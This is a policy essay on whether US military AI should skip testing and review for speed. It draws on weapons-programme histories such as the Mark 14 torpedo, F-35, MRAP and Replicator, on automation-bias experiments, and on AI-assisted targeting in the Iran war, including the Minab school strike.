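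*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related criticism of comparisons with the nuclear arms race. A nuclear explosion shows what a bomb can do, whereas governments often judge military AI by promises and appearances. That makes it easier for officials to lower their standards in response to a capability that a rival doesn't have.

Scharre argues that the American military's slowness doesn't keep it from rushing, because a programme can be slow overall and still hasty at the worst moment. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from initial concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. In such a programme, cutting the tests may save a few months out of decades.

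Another reply is that Russia and China will cut corners whatever the United States does. The National Security Commission on AI thought both countries would probably field systems tested less rigorously than American ones. Scharre doesn't assume they will cooperate, but he still recommends that the United States improve its own testing, because a system that works as intended is an advantage in war. He also wants American officials to publicise some of their safety work, so that rivals have less reason to think they must hurry. It is unclear whether publicity would influence the PLA, which has its own reasons for wanting better weapons.

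#### Don't armies want weapons that work?

Perhaps the best reply to Scharre is that armies have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons. Soldiers don't want drones that attack them, and commanders can't plan around software that fails at random. Horowitz made roughly this argument to NOTUS. Steckler, like the National Security Commission on AI, thinks adoption depends on trust, so deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing could slow adoption. He wants the department to modernise its testing and oversight by investing in better test environments and in teams that try to break the systems.

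These incentives probably prevent many bad decisions, and Scharre acknowledges them. But armies also accept more danger than most organisations. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Commanders regard some accidents as unavoidable when preparing for war, and they don't know how many to expect from a new technology. The developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, for instance, skipped most of their planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a fatal crash.

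An army's wish for reliable weapons also does more to correct some failures than others. If a drone swarm crashes into its own side's trucks, the brigade will complain and somebody will have to fix it. If a planning model regularly overstates how many enemy troops are in a building, the officers who approve the strikes may never find out, because the people who were in the building can't report the error.

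## What does review cost in time, and what has skipping it cost?

The numbers in the worked illustration were invented, but the Pentagon has records of many real weapons programmes. These give some idea of how much delay review causes and what went wrong when officials skipped it. Most of the evidence concerns hardware, or software that changed much more slowly than today's AI models.

### How long major weapons take

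American weapons programmes are slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 17 of the Pentagon's largest unfinished programmes expect to take an average of 149 months, or just over 12 years, to get from their official start to initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the system and can use and maintain it. The 43 programmes that had already reached that point took 132 months on average. The expected average will probably rise, because it leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date, and eight others have postponed tests or other intermediate steps.

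These figures don't show how much of the time was spent on review. GAO mostly blames requirements that officials fixed years in advance and technology that wasn't ready. For example, the Air Force had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites when, in late 2025, its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

Congress has created a faster route, the "middle tier" of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps and under which programmes are supposed to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined entered it with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 are still on this route, and seven of them have technologies that need more development before troops can use them. Skipping steps helped the F-15EX fighter, which started with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years. But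 it couldn't make unready technology work. GAO reported in June 2026 that the Army's augmented-reality headset had yet to deliver an operational capability after three attempts in eight years.

### Why programmes ran late

The Pentagon has twice studied whether testing causes delays. In 2011 Ashton Carter, then its top weapons buyer, and J. Michael Gilmore, who ran the test office, signed a memorandum on 40 programmes with significant delays. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reports that problems found during testing had delayed 37 of them. ExecutiveGov reported that testing itself had delayed seven and was never the main cause.

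The test office (DOT&E) repeated the exercise with 115 programmes in *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). Their delays ranged from six months to 15 years.

| Cause of delay | Programmes (of 115) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in developmental or operational testing | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
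| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 | 23% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most programmes had several causes of delay. The office didn't separate funding from scheduling and management, so the study doesn't show how many programmes were late for lack of money. All 26 programmes with problems in carrying out tests also had at least one other cause of delay. Sixteen of the 26 were Navy programmes, which often had these problems because a ship or a target wasn't available. More targets and test time at sea would have helped these programmes without reducing scrutiny.

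The test office had an obvious interest in this result. It also counted the causes of delays rather than their length, and looked only at programmes that were late. A more serious problem is that when testers found a fault and the programme had to fix it before moving on, the office attributed the delay to the fault. A commander who would gladly have used the weapon with the fault could just as well blame the rule requiring the fix. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on what the fault was, which the totals don't show.

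Still, some support comes from people with different interests. Carter, who signed the 2011 memorandum, was responsible for getting weapons delivered. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) concluded that the test office's oversight had led to few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and schedule.

A late milestone doesn't always keep a weapon from the troops. The longest delay in the 2014 study was 15 years, for the formal decision on full-rate production of the Patriot PAC-3 air defence missile. The Army kept buying the missiles in the meantime and used Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where it hit Iraqi missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft. The same decision for the Reaper drone came more than seven years late, but the delay didn't affect deliveries.

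Testing can also save time by ending bad programmes sooner. Since 1996, the Army had spent more than $1 billion a year on programmes it later cancelled, not counting one very large one. Gilmore thought earlier and more thorough testing might have exposed problems while they were still cheap to fix, or persuaded officials to end the programmes sooner.

### The wait to put software on a network

The complaint that review is slow is strongest for the authorization to operate that software needs. There are no official figures for how long it takes. For *Outpaced*, a CSET study, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government records and found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it.

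The available estimates vary widely:

- FedTech (2025) cited a working group that put a first authorization at six months to three years, with the delay sometimes costing more than $1.5 million per system.
- Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it can take as long as two years, according to GovCIO Media.
- An Agriculture Department official gave 210 days as the average for the whole federal government, MeriTalk reported, though his own department had managed some approvals in two months.
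- A cybersecurity firm told Carroll that its 20 projects had taken up to 36 months.

The figures vary partly because people start counting at different points. A programme manager counts from when the contract is awarded, while the official who signs the authorization counts from when a complete file arrives. Companies that sell faster compliance also have a reason to quote the longer figures.

Carroll argues that when a company seeks its first authorization, much of the time passes before anyone assesses its software. The company must find an official with the legal authority to approve its system and the time to look at it, and no central directory lists these officials. At least one programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than a year. The official's requirements may also be on an internal website that the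 company can't log in to. Access problems like this delayed more than half of the cybersecurity firm's 20 projects. If the Army later wants software that the Air Force has approved, the Army's official may reject the Air Force's paperwork and start again.

A month spent waiting for a password lengthens the delay without reducing risk. It may add risk, because troops keep using the old software in the meantime. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known problems were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting authorization. This is one person's belief about deaths that outsiders can't investigate. But delayed fixes could plausibly lead to deaths, which is a good reason not to assume that waiting is always the safe choice.

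Even when the assessment finally begins, the assessors may not understand the software. Carroll describes staff who ask for documents about physical hardware when the software runs in a commercial cloud. Such an assessment can take weeks and reveal almost nothing.

### Replicator misses its target

Replicator, the Pentagon's program to field thousands of drones by August 2025, is a useful recent test because senior officials pushed for speed from the start. The Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems, more than half of them Switchblade 600 attack drones, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

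Replicator had apparently fielded only hundreds of systems by its deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) attributes that estimate to a former defence official. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until that summer, also gave a figure in the hundreds in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), and said thousands more were on contract and still being produced. The Pentagon refused to give DefenseScoop a figure for its article *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025).

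People who worked on Replicator disagree about why it fell short. Some industry sources told The Washington Times (2025) that the normal acquisition process made it nearly impossible to go from contract to fielded drones in time. Others said the Defense Innovation Unit had favoured new companies that had only prototypes. Sources also mentioned disputes between the unit and the armed services, California wildfires that may have disrupted factories, and a new administration that at first treated Replicator as a Biden project.

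The Wall Street Journal put more emphasis on problems with the drones themselves, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. Some were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in the numbers the Pentagon wanted. A few were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of different drones together. In tests, unmanned boats had rudder failures and systems misidentified objects, according to Asia Times.

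None of these accounts blames senior or legal review. The complaint about the acquisition process may include some testing, but nobody has published how many weeks any particular check took. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) might contain more information, but all of it is classified.

Replicator's defenders would say hundreds of drones in two years is still fast by Pentagon standards. Aditi Kumar, who helped run it, told the Brookings audience that the services and Pentagon offices had done their usual jobs, only faster and with more cooperation. The officials who normally handle testing still did so. She also said the team had knowingly bet on some products that might not be ready in time. Those bets were a reasonable way to build up new suppliers, but they made the deadline much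 harder to meet, and doing fewer tests wouldn't have finished the products.

### Ukraine's software updates

The best evidence that speed matters comes from Ukraine. Allen, who had worked on Ukrainian issues before he joined Replicator, told Brookings that the Ukrainians issued software updates in days or weeks that would typically take the Pentagon months or years. They need to update quickly mainly because Russia jams their drones. By one estimate from 2023, Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely to jamming. If Russia starts jamming a new frequency and a manufacturer takes six months to respond, the manufacturer's drones may be useless for most of that time.

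Allen said that an American brigade commander who received Replicator drones found them among his most lethal weapons in exercises, and that his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, drew a general lesson at the same event: "Give them a 60% solution, they'll figure it out."

Ukraine shortened its approval procedure for new drones during the war but didn't abolish it. Before the defence ministry buys a new model, the manufacturer normally has to demonstrate it in tests, and the ministry then enters it in the military's catalogue, a step known as codification. Units also get drones from volunteers and buy some themselves, and those may face less scrutiny. There seems to be no good public account of which tests a routine software update must pass.

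Most Ukrainian attack drones also still have a pilot who watches through the camera, so the unit usually knows within minutes if an update has made things worse. That check is hard to copy in peacetime. After a bad update, the unit loses some cheap drones and misses a few targets, and the pilots can go back to the old version. This is a strong argument for quick updates to a drone's radio or navigation, but a weaker one for updates to software that ranks targets, because a wrong answer there may look exactly like a right one.

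### What happened when tests were skipped

#### The Mark 14 torpedo, 1941–43

American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that the Navy had never fired with a live warhead at a target. Each one cost about $10,000, a large sum during the Depression, and the Navy didn't want to destroy them in tests. Its magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's keel, was so secret that most crews had never trained with it. Engineers had tried an early version of the exploder on a live torpedo twice, in 1926, and it had worked once.

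The torpedo had three serious faults, and each made the next harder to find. It ran about 11 feet too deep, partly because the dummy warheads used in tests were lighter than the real ones. The magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all. A square hit on a hull, which should have been ideal, tended to jam the firing pin.

Submarine captains reported torpedo failures from the first weeks of the war, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance mostly blamed the captains. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net in Australia and measured how deep the holes were. The Bureau accepted the result that August. The Pacific Fleet's submarines did not disconnect their magnetic exploders until June 1943. A month later the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker, and most of them hit the hull without exploding. Lockwood's staff then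 fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plates. About seven in ten failed in square hits. Crews got a reliable torpedo in the autumn of 1943, about 21 months after Pearl Harbor.

This is a clear case for realistic testing. The tests that eventually exposed the faults needed only a net, a cliff and a crane, and the Navy could have done all of them in the 1930s. The case also shows the weak point in the argument for learning by use, because the crews learned very quickly that something was wrong, but that did them little good until someone with authority believed them.

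#### The F-35

The Pentagon postponed the F-35's operational tests. It signed the first production contract in 2007, completed the tests in 2023 and approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered roughly 1,000 aircraft. Officials counted all of them as low-rate production, so the law requiring operational testing before full-rate production did little to stop their manufacture.

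As testers found faults, mechanics had to modify aircraft already in service. In 2013 the programme expected this rework to cost about $1.7 billion. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, had called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice". GAO has found the same pattern in other programmes. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* noted that too much overlap between testing and production can add costs through more testing, production delays and changes to systems already built.

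The decision can also be defended, because waiting for the last operational test would have left the services without a useful aircraft for eight years. The Marines declared their first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015, and several countries have since used the aircraft in war. Part of that eight-year wait was avoidable, because the final tests depended on a simulator that was years late.

Separately, the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s from July 2023 to July 2024 because the software for their upgraded computers wasn't ready. When it resumed, the first jets it accepted were fit for training but not for combat.

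#### The Army's command network, 2025

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, is the closest of these cases to today's military AI. Anduril leads the work under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and others, and said it had a prototype running in a field test eight weeks after the award. Anduril also said that in a live-fire exercise, artillery crews on the new system fired within seconds while crews on the old one struggled with delays.

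On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the NGC2 prototype, warned colleagues to treat it as "very high risk". Any authorized user could reach all its applications and data, regardless of security clearance, and the system kept no record of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws still awaiting assessment, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli as blaming "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

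Anduril replied that the warning was out of date and that the company had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, described the warning as part of the process for finding and reducing such risks. No enemy is publicly known to have exploited the flaws.

The Army kept working on the network. By August 2026 it was scanning new software continuously, and every application had to pass through code scans and a risk assessment before entering the network, officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. Some soldiers still lost their connection during the exercise, and others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup. The Army has asked for $4 billion for the network in 2027. One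 of its leaders argued in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough".

Both sides can fairly cite this case. A prototype with serious flaws reached soldiers within weeks, did no known harm, and improved over the following year. But it improved because an official whose job was to authorize it examined it and objected in writing, as part of the process companies complain about most.

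#### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

The best argument for skipping steps comes from the Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects explosions from below. In February 2005, when roadside bombs were killing more American troops than any other weapon, Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 MRAPs. Marine Corps headquarters decided to rely on Humvees with extra armour instead. In May 2007 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. By the end of 2008 the Pentagon had sent more than 10,000 to Iraq and Afghanistan. It eventually bought about 27,000 for more than $40 billion.

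To move this fast, officials ordered several models from different manufacturers before testing was complete, and sent vehicles to war while the remaining tests continued. Engineers still ran the most important test, setting off explosives under sample vehicles at a proving ground in Maryland, and the Pentagon dropped some models that did badly.

The haste caused problems. The vehicles were tall and heavy, and they tipped over. Nearly 40 of the 66 MRAP accidents the military recorded between November 2007 and June 2008 involved rollovers, some of them fatal. Many MRAPs were too big for Afghan roads, so the Pentagon had to buy a lighter version. Mechanics also needed many different spare parts because there were so many models.

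Pentagon officials have credited MRAPs with saving thousands of lives. That figure depends on guesses about who would have died in a Humvee, and the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that MRAPs had saved few more lives than cheaper armoured vehicles. But few people who rode in one through a bomb blast would have preferred to wait for the rest of the tests. The longest delay, from February 2005 to May 2007, happened because senior officials hadn't decided that they wanted the vehicles, and had little to do with testing.

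### Which reviews are worth their time

The tests with the best record in these cases were fairly short, used the actual equipment under realistic conditions, and came before the military bought it in large numbers. The torpedo never had such a test, and the F-35's tests ended after some 1,000 deliveries. The MRAP had one for the danger that mattered most, so officials could sensibly leave rollovers and spare parts for later. They also knew roughly how many soldiers they were losing each month to roadside bombs, and the design was decades old. Few AI systems come with a similar estimate of losses or a design that old.

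A security check of who can see what, and whether anyone keeps a record, also seems well worth the time. Chiulli warned of specific faults within months of the contract. There is little benefit in the months that companies spend looking for the right official, or filling in a second service's forms for software that the first has approved. Waiting a year for a target ship also has little benefit, but the remedy for that is more ships and targets. With less independent testing, the Pentagon would probably save less time than it expects and find more faults late. GAO has already warned that faster fielding may outpace the shrunken test office, Military Times (2026) reported.

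None of these cases depended on senior review or the legal review of weapons, so they don't show whether those two reviews are worth the time they take. The cases are also famous, and people remember skipped tests mainly when something went wrong. For every failure like the Mark 14, there may be several weapons that skipped a test and worked well.

#### AI that changes every month

Some lessons from hardware apply poorly to AI. Each faulty torpedo needed a new firing pin and each faulty F-35 needed a mechanic, but a company can correct a program once and send the correction to every unit within days, if the network allows it. Finding a fault after fielding is therefore a much smaller problem for software, unless the fault has already killed someone. This is a real argument for fielding some AI tools before every test is complete, and it is why the 12-year average for ships and aircraft is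 a poor guide to how long to wait before fielding a language model.

But unlike a torpedo with a good firing pin, which kept working, an AI model is soon replaced by a version for which the old test results are only partly valid. Long approvals therefore make little sense for AI models. If a company releases a model every month and authorization takes 210 days, seven newer versions will exist by the time the first is approved. Stanley made the same complaint in defending faster approvals.

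Much of what Chiulli objected to doesn't change every month, though. User permissions, activity records and the ability to switch back to an earlier version belong mostly to the system around the model. Officials can check those thoroughly once, and again when they change, without holding up each new model. The model's own behaviour does need frequent retesting. The Navy's peacetime tests of the Mark 14 gave reassuring results because the dummy warheads were lighter than real ones. Testers could make the same mistake by giving a planning model tidy reports from an old exercise, since wartime reports will be late, contradictory and sometimes planted by the enemy.

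How much testing to repeat for each version depends on how often a new version does worse than the old one on military tasks. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any figures on that.

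## Does speed erode human judgement in the use of force?

The Pentagon relies on people to catch the mistakes that its tests miss. Software that proposes targets goes through few formal reviews, so its main safeguard is the officer who approves each strike. That safeguard probably weakens when the number of proposed targets grows faster than the number of people checking them. The evidence for this is incomplete because no one appears to have published a study that varied the pace of realistic targeting work and counted the mistakes.

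### How approval can become a formality

Suppose 20 officers each spend 12 hours a day checking proposed targets. If their software proposes 200 targets a day, an officer can spend 72 minutes on each. At 1,000 a day, that falls to about 14 minutes, and at 5,000, to less than three.

The two larger volumes come from the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The staff of 20 is invented but not absurd. Before the Iran war, an Army corps using Maven with 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

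With 72 minutes, an officer can compare new satellite pictures with old ones, look up the address and ask when anyone last verified the record. With three minutes, the officer can read the summary and check that the coordinates match it. That check would catch a typing error but not a mistake in the underlying record, because the summary and the coordinates both come from that record. The officer still has the authority to refuse but hasn't seen anything that would justify refusing.

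Habit makes this worse, because after 300 proposals that looked right, an officer will reasonably expect the next one to be right too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate can therefore make its users less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

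Weak review before fielding adds to the problem, because an officer short of time needs to know where the software is most often wrong. Military Times reported figures published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. It has changed a lot since then and is probably better now. But an officer who knew those figures could have accepted most identifications made on a clear day and examined the others closely. Without the figures, the officer would have had to treat both kinds alike.

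### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how this bias varies with people's experience of AI. Horowitz is the former official who helped draft the current Directive 3000.09.

About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they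 described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge makes them careful. The differences are fairly small, however, and the measure includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so it shows how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

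People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing the effect of speed, but it doesn't separate the effect of having less time from the effect of seeing less of the aircraft, and following advice may be sensible when the tail, for example, is hidden.

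#### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
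| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the civilians. They were also more sceptical of AI when asked after the task. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly tended to agree. The result is encouraging because these cadets will soon be officers.

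The 44.4% in the last row probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so if every case were a refusal of good advice, cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion, meaning a refusal to follow good advice from a machine, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

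The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training helped. But in their statistical model, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow bad advice. The civilians also answered three years earlier and came from nine countries, and the cadets got a little course credit for taking part.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, which is the finding most relevant to review. The description made almost no difference among the matched civilians. If officers behave like these cadets, honest test results will help them decide when to trust a system, but a false assurance that it was tested would do them more harm than it would do people who ignore such statements.

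Neither experiment used a working AI system, since the "algorithm" was a label on scripted advice. A current language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The participants judged ten aircraft in a survey that took the cadets about 12 minutes. An officer in the tenth hour of a shift, with hundreds of targets left and a commander waiting, might do worse, or might do better knowing that people will die if the answer is wrong.

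### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft, whose transmitter had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

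A British military inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because engineers had based them on missiles found around the world rather than those Iraq might have. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and to trust the system, and had given them more practice with general threats than with spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't easily compare their picture with anyone else's. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

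On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units faced nine missile attacks in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

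Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures in units that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The crews had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and poor information, and they had been trained to believe the machine was usually right. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied Patriot for many years, wrote that earlier tests had revealed problems with how it classified aircraft and missiles. So testers had done at least part of their job, but the Army hadn't acted on their findings or prepared its crews for the problems.

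A defender of automation could fairly point out that a real anti-radiation missile would have given the crew no more time, and that they might have died waiting for a second opinion. This argument is much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in one place for years.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of AI-assisted targeting. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first week. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reported that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days. That is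 an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

Maven gathers data from many sources and recommends possible actions. Commanders can use it with Claude to list targets of one type, such as radar stations. Kahn and colleagues wrote that it reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. None of this shows how long anyone spent on a particular target. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 would be a poor measure of how carefully they checked each one.

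#### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, and a preliminary military inquiry found that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

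People had several chances to notice the mistake. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and information about the school was public, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. An analyst had written a note about the school, but it was missed because military databases were not connected, The Decoder reported, citing the Los Angeles Times. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

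Reporters have disagreed about how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. In March, former military officials told Semafor that people had built the target list from stale data and that AI would have been less likely to make this error. In October, Bloomberg investigated, drawing on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, and reported that Maven had played a larger part. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarised Bloomberg's findings. The table sets out the evidence on AI's role.

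| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Did Maven recommend the school as a target? | Yes, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Pentagon has not confirmed it. |
| Did staff trust Maven too much? | Some did, according to the same sources. |
| Did AI mistake the school for a base in a picture? | Nothing public suggests so. The reported error was in an old record. |
| Did Claude handle the school's record? | No public information. |
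| Did a person make the final decision? | David Petraeus, a retired general, believes so. The Pentagon has published no record of it. |
| How long did that person examine the target? | No public information. |

Both accounts can be true. People may have left a wrong label in a database for years, and Maven may then have copied the site onto a list of recommended targets. Officers might have assumed from the recommendation that the site had been checked recently, when the software had only repeated the old label. That would be automation bias, even though the software didn't malfunction. But this is an inference from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon's full findings could contradict it.

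Whether a slower campaign would have spared the school is also uncertain. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the failures that contributed to the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. With an extra hour, an officer might have looked at a recent picture and noticed the playground wall, or might have trusted the database anyway. But speed is a poor excuse for not checking, because the site could not move and planners could have verified it months before the war without warning Iran.

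Cuts to the staff who look for such mistakes may have mattered as much as the software. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Hegseth had sharply reduced a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. Central Command had only one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties when the war started, according to Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists didn't assess the school before the strike. If the number of targets rises severalfold while the number of specialists falls to one, most targets will go without a specialist's check.

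The findings reached Central Command in April, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published them. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections, which have now passed. The delay matters because officers in other units that use Maven can't learn from the failure if nobody tells them how it happened.

#### Changes to targeting since the strike

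Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), but details are scarce. A useful procedure might require a recent picture of every fixed target and show the approving officer the date of the last check. Adding a second AI summary drawn from the same database as the first would be a weaker safeguard, because it would repeat the same mistake and make the officer more confident in it.

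The armed forces already had rules about checking targets. FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* reported that a 2016 targeting manual warned that a failure of "due diligence in target development" could damage the United States and its allies. Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out that the law of war also requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. New rules will help only if officers have the time and staff to follow them.

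The Senate's defence bill for this year would require the military to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it plans attacks with AI, according to NOTUS. Directive 3000.09 applies that standard only to weapons, and the bill would extend it to planning software. But the bill doesn't specify what such judgement requires, so an officer who approves a target after three minutes could claim to have exercised it.

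### The case for faster targeting

The most persuasive argument on the other side is that AI could have prevented the strike on the school. In a day, software can compare thousands of old records with recent satellite pictures, which no staff of analysts could do. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious sites for a person to examine. This seems right, and the comparison would probably be cheap. This use of AI would also slow some strikes down, because every flag would give an officer a reason to stop and look. Nobody has published results showing how many wrong targets such a tool finds or how many false alarms it raises.

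People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In the 2024 figures for Maven, human analysts misidentified about one object in six. A fair comparison is therefore between AI-assisted officers and the tired, hurried officers who would otherwise do the work. The *Vincennes* incident still supports the worry about speed, since the crew had only minutes to decide while also fighting Iranian boats.

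Central Command argues that faster work leaves more time for hard decisions. Its spokesman told Bloomberg that AI screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on "higher-level analysis and verification". If software cuts an hour of sorting to a minute, an officer can spend the other 59 minutes on checking. But a commander can also use that time to attack more targets, and the pace of the first day in Iran suggests that at least some of it was used this way. Commanders make this choice when they decide how many targets a day each officer should handle, so they could also limit that number.

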